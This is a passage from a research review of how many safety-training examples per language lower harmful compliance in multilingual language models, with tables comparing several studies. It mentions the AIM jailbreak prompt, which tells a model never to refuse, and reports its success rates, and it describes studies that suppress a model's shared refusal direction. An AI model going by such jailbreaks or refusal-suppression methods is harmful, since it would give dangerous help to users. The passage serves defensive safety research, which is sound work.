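For a developer with safety data in many languages, the question is instead whether the missing languages need their own examples. Neuwinger and colleagues built their dataset, MSafeTemp, from harmful English prompts. They replaced the dangerous words in each prompt with labelled gaps, translated the template, and filled the gaps with new terms in the target language. They tested on the same 200 requests as in their comparison of open models, which come from HarmBench, an existing English collection. Because the training and test prompts came from different collections, this was a harder test of generalisation than the RefusEU one.

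The researchers list training rows by type, but not how many safety examples each language has. The full mixture has 207,792 rows that pair a harmful prompt with a refusal, or about 4,700 per language if they are spread evenly. The mixture also has roughly two million harmless requests and general instructions, from which the researchers had removed answers that open with a refusal.

Only the Apertus models, from a Swiss public research project, received the full mixture. Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B received a 400,000-row sample with the same proportions. This works out to about 840 refusals per language, or about 950 if the sample followed the training weights instead of the row counts. The DPO stage that followed added few safety examples. For Apertus, it included only 5,088 pairs with harmful prompts, about 116 per language, because the fine-tuned model seldom gave a harmful answer that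 could serve as the rejected one.

The table gives average harmful-compliance rates before and after the whole procedure, leaving out English.

| Model | Estimated refusals per trained language | 43 trained languages (%) | 16 held-out languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | about 4,700 | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 840 | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | about 840 | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 |

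On average, harmful compliance in a language with no examples ended up within about 1 point of that in a language with hundreds or thousands. A general rise in refusals doesn't explain this in Apertus, because it refused fewer harmless prompts after the training than before.

This experiment gave the models no safety examples in the held-out languages, but all three had earlier safety training, which could explain the results in those languages. A further run makes that explanation less likely. Neuwinger and colleagues used the same data to train the base version of Apertus-8B, which had not been taught to refuse, and it complied with an average of 1.5% of requests outside English. They don't report trained and held-out languages separately for that run, but even if compliance were zero in every trained language, the 16 held-out languages could average no more than about 6%.

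Similarity to a trained language can't be the main reason for the transfer, because Basque and Georgian have no relatives in the training set and still ended at 1.7% and 1.3% in Apertus. Several other held-out languages do have close relatives there. Bosnian is nearly identical to Croatian and Serbian, and Urdu is close to Hindi.

### Hausa, Zulu and Amharic

Most of the remaining gap in Apertus comes from two languages. Without Hausa and Zulu, the held-out average is 1.4%, against 1.1% for the trained languages. In Llama, the other 14 held-out languages average 1.7%, slightly better than the trained ones. The five sub-Saharan African languages in the test show where a dose of zero falls short:

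| Language | In the training data | Apertus-8B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Olmo-3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | Yes | 31.8 → 1.3 | 15.3 → 3.6 | 5.8 → 23.1 |
| Swahili | Yes | 13.9 → 1.4 | 16.8 → 2.6 | 20.3 → 1.0 |
| Yoruba | Yes | 26.7 → 1.2 | 20.4 → 2.4 | 15.7 → 2.6 |
| Hausa | No | 11.1 → 6.9 | 8.7 → 3.6 | 19.4 → 6.0 |
| Zulu | No | 12.4 → 9.7 | 26.9 → 6.4 | 16.7 → 3.2 |

Apertus began with higher rates of harmful compliance in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba than in Hausa and Zulu, but finished with much lower rates in the first three. Training in 44 other languages reduced its harmful compliance by only about a fifth in Zulu and less than two fifths in Hausa. The training set included Swahili, which is a Bantu language like Zulu, but this did little to reduce harmful compliance in Zulu.

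The Yoruba and Amharic results in Apertus are also relevant to the hypothesis of a high floor. The model ended at 1.2% in Yoruba, so its floor in that language can't be much higher on this test. At least in this model, a language with little text available for pretraining could reach nearly the same level as German or French. This is an inference from an end point, at an estimated 4,700 examples, and it doesn't show whether Yoruba needed more examples than German to reach that level.

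In Amharic, by contrast, Olmo's harmful-compliance rate rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though the language was in the training data. The starting rate may have been low because Olmo could barely write Amharic and so couldn't give much harmful help in it. Before training, its lowest rates were in Welsh, Armenian, Amharic and Georgian, and its highest were in Korean and Thai. Training on thousands of Amharic texts, including harmless answers, might have taught it enough of the language to comply.

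The figure may also rest on very few answers. Neuwinger and colleagues calculated rates only from answers the judge could score, and they note that at least one language in Olmo's results after training had fewer than 30 of these. They don't name the language, but if it was Amharic, 23.1% could mean 3 harmful answers out of 13, or 6 out of 26. Either way, the case is a reason to distrust a low starting rate in a language the model barely knows, and it is weak evidence that safety examples can backfire. Without Amharic, Olmo's average over the trained languages would be 2.3% instead of 2.8%.

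### Examples in one other language or in dozens

Safety data in English can achieve most of the possible reduction in harmful compliance in another language, even with no examples in that language. In the 70B Llama model, English pairs produced 88% of the fall that balanced training produced in the lower-resource group. In the 8B model, they did as well as the same number of pairs in the language itself. The remainder is hard to predict, however. For the same model, it was 2% in Polish and 20% in Slovenian, and Slovenian could not have been identified in advance from its starting rate or the usual resource levels.

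With training data in dozens of languages, the model is nearly as safe in a typical held-out language as in a trained one, and the failures are confined to a few languages that it probably knows poorly. The two experiments used different models, training methods and tests, so they aren't a controlled comparison of one training language with dozens. Within RefusEU, though, the average rate in the lower-resource group also fell in the 70B results, from 9.1% to 5.2%, when the training data grew from one higher-resource language to six.

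The base model also matters. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), a study of how models share safety behaviour between languages, reports a comparison in which the training data covered only high-resource languages. After this training, Gemma-2-9B complied with 1.2% of requests in AdvBench-X, a multilingual set of harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B complied with 5.9%. On MultiJail, the test set that Deng and colleagues built, Qwen3-8B still complied with 23.4%.

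Transfer can also reach well beyond the family of the training languages. Neuwinger and colleagues tested a public version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further trained on RefusEU, which contains only European languages. The model gave no harmful answers to MultiJail requests in Bengali, Swahili or Javanese. However, the unmodified model had complied with only 4.3% of those requests under the same judge, so there was little harmful compliance to remove. MultiJail also has no harmless requests, so it can't show whether the model simply refuses everything.

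The number of examples a new language needs therefore depends on what the model has already learned in other languages. Suppose a developer has trained Apertus on the 44 languages of MSafeTemp and is deciding where to add more examples. Harmful compliance in Galician is already at 0.8% with no Galician examples, so adding 4,700 refusals could lower it by less than a point. The same number in Zulu might lower the Zulu rate by 8 points, if Zulu responded as Swahili did.

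## Doses in between and where the curves level off

A few experiments outside English have tested doses between zero and thousands. Most are small, or change something else along with the dose.

### Three mixtures but only two doses

In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) trained Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model, on three mixtures containing 0%, 15% or 100% safety data. Native speakers had written about 900 harmful prompts in each of eight languages. The researchers took 100 prompts per language, used a second model to rephrase them into a larger set, and generated a pair of answers to each. They trained and tested Aya 23 in only six of the languages, leaving out Serbian and Filipino.

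The three mixtures cover only two doses of safety data, zero and about 910 examples per language, assuming an even spread. The zero-dose mixture has 60,000 general examples. The all-safety mixture has 5,457 examples, and the 15% mixture has 35,457, which fits the same 5,457 plus 30,000 general examples. These last two mixtures therefore differ only in their general data.

Aakanksha and colleagues give rates by language for the 15% mixture. They tested every language on translations of the same English prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

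| Language | Before training (%) | After SFT (%) | After SFT and DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 37.2 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| Spanish | 33.5 | 15.6 | 15.1 |
| French | 31.8 | 15.5 | 18.4 |
| Arabic | 30.0 | 12.9 | 12.6 |
| Russian | 28.5 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Hindi | 26.9 | 14.2 | 15.5 |

After both training steps, the rate had fallen by 69% in English but only 43% in Hindi, which could mean either that the model learns more slowly in Hindi or that its rate levels off higher there. However, French has far more text on the web than Hindi, and its rate fell by only 42%. On prompts that native speakers wrote in each language, the rate fell by 72% in Hindi and 32% in French. Aakanksha and colleagues suggest that their methods may help most in languages with little pretraining data, but the results on translated prompts don't support that.

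The rate of harmful answers the model ended up with also depends on the judge. On a smaller sample of prompts, native speakers rated 30.5% of the final model's answers as harmful, while GPT-4 rated 14.4% as harmful.

### Fifteen to fifty examples in each of ten languages

Deng and colleagues tested much smaller doses with their Self-Defence method, in which a model writes its own training data. ChatGPT (a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo) expanded a few English seed examples into 50 request-and-answer pairs, 15 for safety and 35 general. It then translated them into nine other languages, and the researchers fine-tuned it on all 500 pairs.

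In the nine languages other than English, the share of unsafe answers fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. With the same requests placed behind AIM, an English role-play instruction that tells the model never to refuse, the share fell from 80.9% to 60.0%.

They then varied the number of safety examples while keeping 50 pairs per language, and tested each version on 30 prompts in each of the ten languages. They reported the share of safe answers, so the remainder in the table includes irrelevant answers as well as harmful ones. The last column is the average accuracy on two multilingual reasoning tests.

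| Safety examples per language | General examples per language | Not safe, direct prompts (%) | Not safe, with AIM (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 17.7 | 63.0 | 46.7 |
| 15 | 35 | 7.0 | 66.0 | 41.4 |
| 35 | 15 | 4.7 | 31.0 | 40.8 |
| 50 | 0 | 2.3 | 16.3 | 35.3 |

On direct prompts, the version with 15 safety examples per language gave 60% fewer unsafe or irrelevant answers than the version with none. Each later increase in examples removed only seven more of these answers out of 300, which could be due to chance. So the curve may have been nearly flat after 15 examples, or still falling at 50.

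With AIM, 15 examples made no difference, but the harmful compliance rate then fell by about half with each further increase in examples. The English curve that Pham and colleagues measured on adversarial prompts also had a slow start, though a less pronounced one.

Before any fine-tuning, ChatGPT answered about 19% of the AIM prompts safely, averaged over the ten languages. After fine-tuning on harmless pairs alone, it answered 37% safely, and adding 15 safety examples per language didn't raise that figure. The two tests used different numbers of prompts, but most of the fall in unsafe answers from 80.9% to 60.0% may have come from the fine-tuning itself rather than the safety examples.

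Deng and colleagues don't break this comparison down by language, and with 30 prompts per language, a single answer would change that language's rate by more than 3 points. Still, with 50 safety examples per language, only seven of the 300 answers to direct prompts were not safe. Even if all seven were in Bengali, Swahili or Javanese, the three low-resource languages in the test, the combined rate there would be 7 out of 90, or about 8%. Before fine-tuning, about 22% of ChatGPT's answers in those languages were unsafe or irrelevant.

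So 50 examples in each language were enough to bring this model's rate of unsafe answers fairly low across the three languages combined. Each language may also have benefited from the 450 examples in the other nine. Before the experiment, ChatGPT had already had extensive safety training and gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of direct English requests.

### Changing the share instead of the dose

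In the Self-Defence test, each added safety example replaced a general one, so moving from 15 to 50 safety examples per language removed all 35 general examples. The increase in refusals and the loss of accuracy could each have come from adding safety examples or from removing general ones. In the experiment by Aakanksha and colleagues, moving from the 15% mixture to the 100% mixture raised the share of safety examples without changing the dose.

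The distinction matters because the count and the share probably have different effects. The count limits how many kinds of harmful request training can cover. The share affects how much of the training pushes the model towards refusing, while general examples push it towards answering. A developer with 200 refusals in Zulu can raise their share by deleting general data or repeating the refusals, but neither adds new harmful requests to the training data.

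Four training runs could separate the two effects:

| Safety examples | Total examples | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | 5 |
| 100 | 500 | 20 |
| 400 | 8,000 | 5 |
| 400 | 2,000 | 20 |

The two runs at 5% would end at the same harmful compliance rate if only the share of safety examples mattered, while the two runs with 100 safety examples would do so if only the count mattered. Researchers would also have to train every run for the same number of steps, since a larger dataset otherwise means longer training. None of the multilingual experiments here uses this design.

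### A Japanese curve that is still falling

One experiment in Japanese added safety data without removing general data. *AnswerCarefully* (Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 1,800 questions that people wrote in Japanese, each with a reference answer. The researchers added either 762 or 1,464 of these to about 132,000 general examples in Japanese and English, and fine-tuned LLM-jp-13B-v2.0, a Japanese model with 13 billion parameters, on the mixture. In further runs, they copied the safety data 16 times. GPT-4 scored the answers to 336 other questions from the set, and the violation rate is the share it judged unsafe.

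| Distinct safety examples | Copies of each | Share of training data (%) | Violation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 44.5 |
| 762 | 1 | 0.6 | 35.7 |
| 1,464 | 1 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| 762 | 16 | 8.4 | 21.8 |
| 1,464 | 16 | 15.1 | 15.3 |

Without copying, the rate falls almost linearly across the first three rows, by about 1.2 points for each additional 100 examples. These rows show no sign of a floor, so they can't be used to identify a saturation point. Even if the floor were zero, fitting the exponential formula would require a k of about 3,000, compared with about 155 for the English curve.

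These results don't show that Japanese needs twenty times as many examples as English. Many of the Japanese questions call for a careful answer instead of a refusal, and they cover misinformation and bias as well as requests for dangerous help, so a model probably can't handle them all just by learning to refuse. Safety examples also made up a smaller share of the training data than in most of the English runs.

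The results with copied data suggest that the low share of safety examples held the model back. Sixteen copies of 762 examples gave a lower violation rate than one copy of 1,464, although the model saw about half as many different questions. Variety also helped, since the larger set lowered the rate by another 6.5 points when both sets were copied 16 times. Part of that drop may be due to a closer match with the test, because the researchers had adjusted the categories between the two versions of the data and tested on the newer one.

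In *LLM-jp* (2024), a paper from the project behind the model, three people rated answers to 61 questions and also found fewer violations after training on the Japanese safety data.

### The measured curves side by side

The table puts these experiments next to the English curve. The saturation point uses a margin of 2 percentage points, as before. The starting rate for Aya 23 is its rate before training.

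| Experiment | Model | Languages | Safety examples per language | Start (%) | Lowest rate (%) | Saturation point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | LLaMA 2 7B | English | 0 to 1,000, in eight steps | about 58 | 7.1 | 350 to 500 |
| Deng and colleagues, direct prompts | ChatGPT | Average of ten | 0, 15, 35, 50 | 17.7 | 2.3 | about 50 or below |
| Deng and colleagues, with AIM | ChatGPT | Average of ten | 0, 15, 35, 50 | 63.0 | 16.3 | Not reached |
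| Suzuki and colleagues, one copy | LLM-jp 13B | Japanese | 0, 762, 1,464 | 44.5 | 27.4 | Not reached |
| Aakanksha and colleagues, 15% mixture | Aya 23 8B | Average of six | 0, about 910 | 31.3 | 13.6 | Unknown, only two doses |

The figure for ChatGPT on direct prompts follows from its low rate, which at 2.3% could fall by little more than 2 points even if it reached zero. But that rate is an average over ten languages, so one of them may still be improving slowly. English is the only language here with enough doses tested to show both a steep fall and a plateau.

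Research on toxicity has tested more doses, but it doesn't show how harmful compliance changes with dose. In *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on 30, 60 or 90 inoffensive texts per language in seven languages. Their largest dose combined the texts from all the languages, so it changed both the amount of data and the mix of languages. They measured how toxic the models' sentence continuations were, and the training texts contained no refusals.

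Different languages may not follow the same curve. In single-language runs, training Aya Expanse 8B on 300 Spanish texts lowered its toxicity score by about 10 points on average across the test languages, from a starting average of 23. Training it on 300 Hindi texts raised the score by almost as much, so toxicity in that experiment might have risen with the number of Hindi texts.

Languages with little data often have too few examples for such an experiment. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) is about rewriting toxic sentences in Tatar, a Turkic language of Russia. It tested the effect of training-set size in Russian and English, which had 12,206 and 19,744 examples, compared with 400 for Tatar.

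Studies of larger datasets also tend to change quality along with quantity. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor et al., 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes one on Hindi in which 40,000 filtered preference examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. This suggests that most of the unfiltered examples added little, but it doesn't show where the curve for either kind of data levels off.

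### Forty examples for ordinary instructions

Researchers have studied the effect of small amounts of multilingual training data more systematically for ordinary helpful answers than for safety. In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model pretrained on hundreds of languages. Their dataset contained 4,640 English instructions with answers, along with translations into 11 other languages. Each training mixture included every example once, in only one language.

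The researchers replaced between 1% and 100% of the English examples with an even mix of the 12 languages. To score a model in Swahili, for instance, they compared its answers with those of a model trained on all 4,640 examples in Swahili. A score of 50% meant that a judge model rated the two sets of answers equally good.

Replacing 1% of the data with 40 examples across 11 languages, fewer than four per language, markedly improved the answers. Larger multilingual shares brought smaller gains. When all 12 languages had equal shares, each had only about 390 examples, yet in eight of them the model did about as well as, or better than, the one trained entirely in that language.

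In another set of runs, the researchers trained on six languages and held out six others for testing, and 1% of multilingual data again improved scores in both groups. When they instead varied the number of training languages, scores in the held-out languages rose until there were three or four training languages, then seemed to level off close to 50%.

Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, found a similar plateau in Llama 2 7B, whose pretraining text was about 90% English. They began with 3,200 English conversations and replaced 200 at a time with conversations in another language, adding Spanish, Russian, German, Chinese and French in turn. In most languages, including languages with no training examples, helpfulness jumped when they added Spanish and stopped improving once the data contained three languages.

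A few languages were enough when each added language had exactly 200 examples. The experiment didn't test other doses, such as 20 or 2,000, so it can't show whether adding languages matters more than adding examples per language. Shaham and colleagues did vary the number of examples per language, but the number of English examples fell at the same time.

In Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, helpfulness remained low whatever the mixture, and most answers were nonsense that looked fluent at first. Llama 2's pretraining data contained hardly any text in these languages. For ordinary instructions, this resembles the invented language C, whose curve levels off early at a poor result.

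### Would refusals spread as easily?

Refusal may behave similarly, because a model that already refuses well in English is in much the same position as PaLM 2, which had learned to follow instructions from thousands of English examples. A few examples in other languages might then be enough to extend the behaviour. ChatGPT's improvement on direct prompts with 15 safety examples per language fits this idea. So does Neuwinger and colleagues' finding that, after training in 44 languages, responses in held-out languages were almost as safe as those in the trained ones.

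The comparison depends on the English data, though, because the instruction experiment mixed its 40 multilingual examples with about 4,600 English ones. A fair test for refusal would combine thousands of English refusals with 40 in other languages, and none of the experiments here did that. Forty refusals alone would probably have much less effect, since the first 50 safety examples in English lowered harmful compliance by only about 7 points.

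A small share of failures also barely lowers an average helpfulness score, even when the same share would be too high for safety. If a model does as well as the Swahili-trained one on 95% of Swahili instructions and worse on the remaining 5%, it scores 47.5%, just below the 50% that means equality. A model that refuses 95% of harmful Swahili requests still answers one in twenty, which may be far too many. A plateau in average helpfulness is therefore weak evidence of how many examples it takes to remove the last few harmful answers.

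Part of the gain in instruction following may also have no equivalent in refusal. Kew and colleagues gave the lowest possible score to any answer in the wrong language, so a model could raise its score greatly just by learning to reply in the user's language. Safety tests usually don't require a reply in that language. Krasnodębska and colleagues, for example, counted refusals in another language as safe.

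Weak knowledge of a language also keeps helpfulness low, but it can make the harmful-compliance rate look good, as it may have done for Olmo in Amharic.

Refusal of direct requests may well follow the same pattern as instruction following, if the model knows the language and already refuses reliably in English. The pattern does not predict refusal of adversarial requests well. With the AIM jailbreak prompt, 15 examples per language did not reduce ChatGPT's harmful compliance, and the large improvements came between 15 and 50 examples.

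### The three hypotheses against the measured doses

None of these experiments measures full curves for both a high-resource and a low-resource language under matched conditions, and no published study appears to have done so. The evidence for the three hypotheses therefore comes from averages, single languages and end points.

No row in the comparison table directly supports the hypothesis that low-resource languages need more examples. The Japanese curve falls slowly, but Japanese is a high-resource language by the Common Crawl measure. The small fall in Hindi in the Aya 23 experiment might count as support, but the fall in French was just as small.

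A comparison of Arabic and Bengali at one dose is equally unclear. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, fine-tuned several models on the same harmful requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The table gives SFT results for two models on two test sets. Qin and colleagues counted both unsafe and invalid answers as failures.

| Model | Test set | Arabic (%) | Bengali (%) |
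|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | MultiJail | 12.7 → 3.8 | 22.2 → 8.9 |
| Qwen-3-8B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 13.4 → 9.2 | 21.8 → 22.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MultiJail | 11.4 → 11.1 | 14.0 → 1.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PKU-SafeRLHF | 8.4 → 0.6 | 15.4 → 2.2 |

Bengali, the lower-resource language, ended up worse in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth it did much better, with the same model and the same training data. The Llama results are also hard to trust because the training reduced the model's score on a multilingual knowledge test from 48% to 18%. Results from one dose can't show whether Qwen was learning slowly in Bengali or had stopped improving.

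The best evidence that low-resource languages need fewer examples comes from ChatGPT on direct prompts. After 50 examples per language, at most about 8% of its answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese were unsafe or irrelevant. This shows that a small number can be enough, but not that English needs more. ChatGPT was already refusing nearly all direct English requests, so there was no English curve for comparison.

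Evidence of strong transfer supports the same hypothesis. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024), after DPO on English data alone, the probability that the multilingual model mGPT would produce a toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, which don't form a low-resource group. The study measured toxicity, not refusal, but its results are consistent with the large effect of English safety data in the RefusEU experiment.

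No row shows harmful compliance in a low-resource language levelling off at a high rate. The limit of about 8% for ChatGPT is evidence against a very high floor for direct requests in that model. In Aya 23, Hindi was within 3 points of English after SFT, although Hindi isn't low-resource by Deng and colleagues' cutoff.

The clearest apparent plateau is Swahili in Qwen-3-8B. On MultiJail, 94.9% of the model's answers counted as failures before training and 96.2% after SFT, which didn't include Swahili. Even the best method that Qin and colleagues tested, in which the model learns from its own reasoning in English, left the rate at 63.8%. Most of these remaining failures came from the model not writing usable Swahili, since 57.1% of all answers were invalid and only 6.7% were unsafe.

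## Why low-resource languages may level off at a worse rate

The argument that low-resource languages level off at a higher rate of harmful compliance goes back to Shen and colleagues. They trained LLaMA 2 7B, a base model from 2023, on the same safety data in five high-resource and five low-resource languages, and harmful compliance fell about twice as far in the high-resource languages. They traced the gap to pretraining. If they were right, more safety examples would do little to close it.

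### Equal data, unequal results

Shen and colleagues started with HH-RLHF, an English dataset that pairs each prompt with an answer people preferred and one they rejected. They translated it into the other nine languages with an open translation model, then trained on all ten versions together, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning. For comparison, they tested Llama 2 Chat, Meta's safety-trained version of the same base model. The table gives harmful-compliance rates in percent, counting only answers relevant to the request. After SFT, 38% of answers in the high-resource group and 28% in the low-resource group were relevant.

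| Language | Base model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86 | 52 | 63 | 30 |
| Chinese | 76 | 59 | 69 | 43 |
| Spanish | 79 | 54 | 64 | 36 |
| Portuguese | 76 | 60 | 65 | 35 |
| French | 70 | 62 | 69 | 34 |
| High-resource average | 77.4 | 57.4 | 66.0 | 35.6 |
| Hausa | 89 | 69 | 78 | 49 |
| Igbo | 82 | 70 | 79 | 69 |
| Halh Mongolian | 83 | 73 | 75 | 64 |
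| Urdu | 74 | 68 | 80 | 59 |
| Kamba | 74 | 73 | 78 | 44 |
| Low-resource average | 80.4 | 70.6 | 78.0 | 57.0 |

The two groups started only 3 points apart, so neither had much of an advantage before training. SFT then lowered the average by 20.0 points in the high-resource languages and by 9.8 in the low-resource ones. (The paper prints a fall of 23.0 points for the high-resource group, apparently because the researchers subtracted from 80.4% instead of 77.4%. The same slip affects the other two methods.)

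Results varied considerably within each group of languages. The Hausa rate fell by 20 points, as much as the high-resource average, while the French rate fell by only 8 and the Kamba rate barely changed. A rule that low-resource languages respond half as well as high-resource ones would have been wrong about both Hausa and French.

Training on one language at a time gave a sharper contrast. SFT on English data alone halved the English rate, from 86% to 43%, while SFT on Kamba data alone moved the Kamba rate from 74% to 75%. This is the best evidence in the experiment for a limit specific to the language, because the Kamba rate did not fall even when the Kamba examples had no other language to compete with.

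### A reward model that was guessing

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model, which reads two answers to the same prompt and predicts which one people would prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model can't tell a refusal from a harmful answer in Igbo, training on its scores for Igbo answers won't teach the language model to refuse harmful requests.

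The reward model picked the preferred answer 63.3% of the time in the high-resource languages and 49.4% of the time in the low-resource ones, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When Shen and colleagues added training data designed to sharpen the contrast between good and bad answers, accuracy in the low-resource group reached 49.9%.

Reinforcement learning raised the low-resource average from 70.6% to 78.0%, which undid three quarters of the gain from SFT. It started from the SFT model, so it should have improved on that model's rate. Urdu and Kamba ended with higher rates than the untrained base model.

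If a reward model scores responses at chance, reinforcement learning would reach a floor that more prompts couldn't lower, because they would only add more random scores. This limit doesn't apply to SFT or DPO, which use no separate reward model, and a developer could replace the reward model with a better one. Results in the high-resource languages also worsened during reinforcement learning, from 57.4% to 66.0%, so this run was weak everywhere and provides little evidence of what the method can do in Hausa.

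### The inference to pretraining

Shen and colleagues inferred by elimination that the model had read too little Hausa or Kamba text in pretraining to learn much from examples in those languages. The base model complied at similar rates in both groups, and the safety data was balanced across languages, so neither could explain the gap.

They tested this with ALMA, a version of LLaMA 2 7B with further pretraining on multilingual text. After the same SFT, ALMA's low-resource average was 68.2%, compared with 70.6% for LLaMA 2, and they took the improvement as support. But the high-resource average also fell by 2.4 points, from 57.4% to 55.0%, so the gap between the groups was 13.2 points with either model. If scarce pretraining text particularly hurt the low-resource languages, adding more should have narrowed the gap. ALMA may have been trained on too little text in these five languages to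 make a difference.

There are other reasons to doubt that 70.6% is a floor. The experiment tested only one dose, and the paper doesn't state how many examples that was. Llama 2 Chat, which is built on the same base model, has a lower low-resource average of 57.0%. In Kamba, where SFT had seemed useless, its rate is 44%. This rules out 73% as the lowest rate LLaMA 2 could reach in Kamba, but it isn't a second point on the same curve, because Meta hasn't disclosed how much safety data it used or in which languages. But the gap between high- and low-resource languages was wider in Llama 2 Chat, at about 21 points, so low-resource languages could still level off at a higher rate than high-resource ones, somewhere below 57%.

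This SFT recipe is also a poor guide to how low harmful compliance can go in any language, because the model still gave harmful answers in 52% of the relevant cases in English, the language it knew best. Pham and colleagues brought the same base model down to about 7% with 1,000 English examples, though on a different test that used adversarial prompts. The weakness probably lies in the data or in how long the training ran. The SFT run updated only a small set of added weights, but that was not the cause. Updating the whole model instead still gave a low-resource average of 70.0%.

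Machine translation may also account for part of the gap. The English examples needed no translation, while every Kamba example went through a model that probably translates Kamba badly. The same model translated the test requests, and translated the answers back into English for scoring. Shen and colleagues list translation noise among their limitations. Poor translation could also explain the reward model's failure, if it made the preferred and rejected answers harder to tell apart. If translation is the cause, the same number of examples taught the model less in low-resource languages, and researchers would need to try better data before blaming pretraining.

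### The same languages in 2026

In 2026, Neuwinger and colleagues also tested two of the five low-resource languages, Hausa and Urdu. LLaMA 2 had ended at 69% in Hausa and 68% in Urdu after training on examples in both. The newer models were given no MSafeTemp examples in either language. After training on 44 other languages, they ended between 3.6% and 6.9% in Hausa and between 1.3% and 5.2% in Urdu. Irish, Welsh and Luxembourgish, which have little text on the web and were also held out, ended between 0.6% and 2.8%.

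These final rates come from different models, data and judges, and the newer models had already had safety training. They show only that a language can have little text and still reach a low rate. Together with the low rates that Apertus reached in Amharic and Yoruba once it had examples in those languages, they are enough to reject the claim that low-resource languages level off at a high rate as a general rule.

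The Hausa result isn't enough to reject the pretraining explanation. Newer models were typically trained on far more text than LLaMA 2, including more in low-resource languages, and that may be why safety training now works in Hausa. In that case, the rate at which harmful compliance levels off would fall as base models improve, and a result from 2024 would soon be out of date.

The compliance rate that remains after training also depends on the requests. Apertus still complied with 6.9% of translated harmful requests in Hausa after training. Neuwinger and colleagues also wrote versions that refer to local groups, places and events, about 160 per language on average. On those, its Hausa rate fell from 17.0% to 0.0% with training. The set is small, but if poor knowledge of Hausa determined the remaining rate, requests full of Hausa references should hardly have been easier to refuse.

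The best remaining candidate for a high floor is Swahili in Qwen-3-8B, where almost every answer counted as a failure before and after SFT. Qin and colleagues also tried DPO, which left the failure rate unchanged at 94.9%. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the Swahili failure rate was 50.8% after SFT and 53.3% after DPO. The two models are the same size but ended more than 40 points apart, so a Swahili floor is meaningful only for a specific model. Neither model trained on any Swahili safety examples, so this plateau shows the limits of transfer more than those of Swahili data.

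### What a safety example has to change

To refuse a harmful request in Hausa, a model has to interpret the request, detect that it is harmful, and refuse as a result. If the model has already learned the later steps from English training, a few Hausa examples might be enough to connect Hausa to them. The model has much more to learn from the Hausa examples if its representation of harmful requests in Hausa is unrelated to the one it uses for English, or if it hardly represents them at all.

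Researchers can look for the connection in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model reads a prompt. They average the activations over a set of harmful prompts, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The result, r, is a direction in the model's activation space. The model represents a prompt as harmful when the prompt's activations lie far along r, and a model with safety training tends to refuse such prompts. Computing r separately in English and in Hausa shows whether the model uses the same signal for harmfulness in both languages.

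In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed a refusal direction for each of 14 languages. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts per language, translating the English prompts into the other 13. The directions were nearly parallel. They also tested the models on 572 harmful prompts per language and found that interfering with the English direction while the models were running reduced refusals in all the other languages. The models' refusals in Thai or Arabic therefore depended on much the same signal as their refusals in English.

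This is the optimistic finding for the dose, because a model with one shared mechanism shouldn't have to relearn refusal in every language. English examples should therefore lower the starting rate of harmful compliance in other languages, and k should be small. A shared mechanism also gives no reason to expect a higher floor.

Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language in the set, was the exception. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of harmful Yoruba requests, Qwen2.5-7B with 74.0% and Gemma-2-9B with 56.6%, while none exceeded 10% in English. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the English signal in Gemma, compliance fell to 0% in most languages but only to 28% in Yoruba. They caution that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely little data.

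Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts. In English, the two kinds of prompt form distinct clusters of activations, while in other languages the clusters overlap. They measured this with the silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when clusters are more distinct. In Llama, the score was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.24 for German, Thai and Chinese. Yoruba scored higher than German, at 0.32, yet Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to harmful prompts that lie close together without being well separated from harmless ones. Because of this mismatch between score and compliance, the silhouette score alone can't identify the languages that need more examples.

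### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

One low-resource language is weak evidence that a signal is universal. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with three more: Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian; Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia; and Tajik, which is close to Persian but uses the Cyrillic alphabet.

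| Language | Harmful compliance (%) | Compliance with the English signal strengthened (%) | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 1 | 0.169 |
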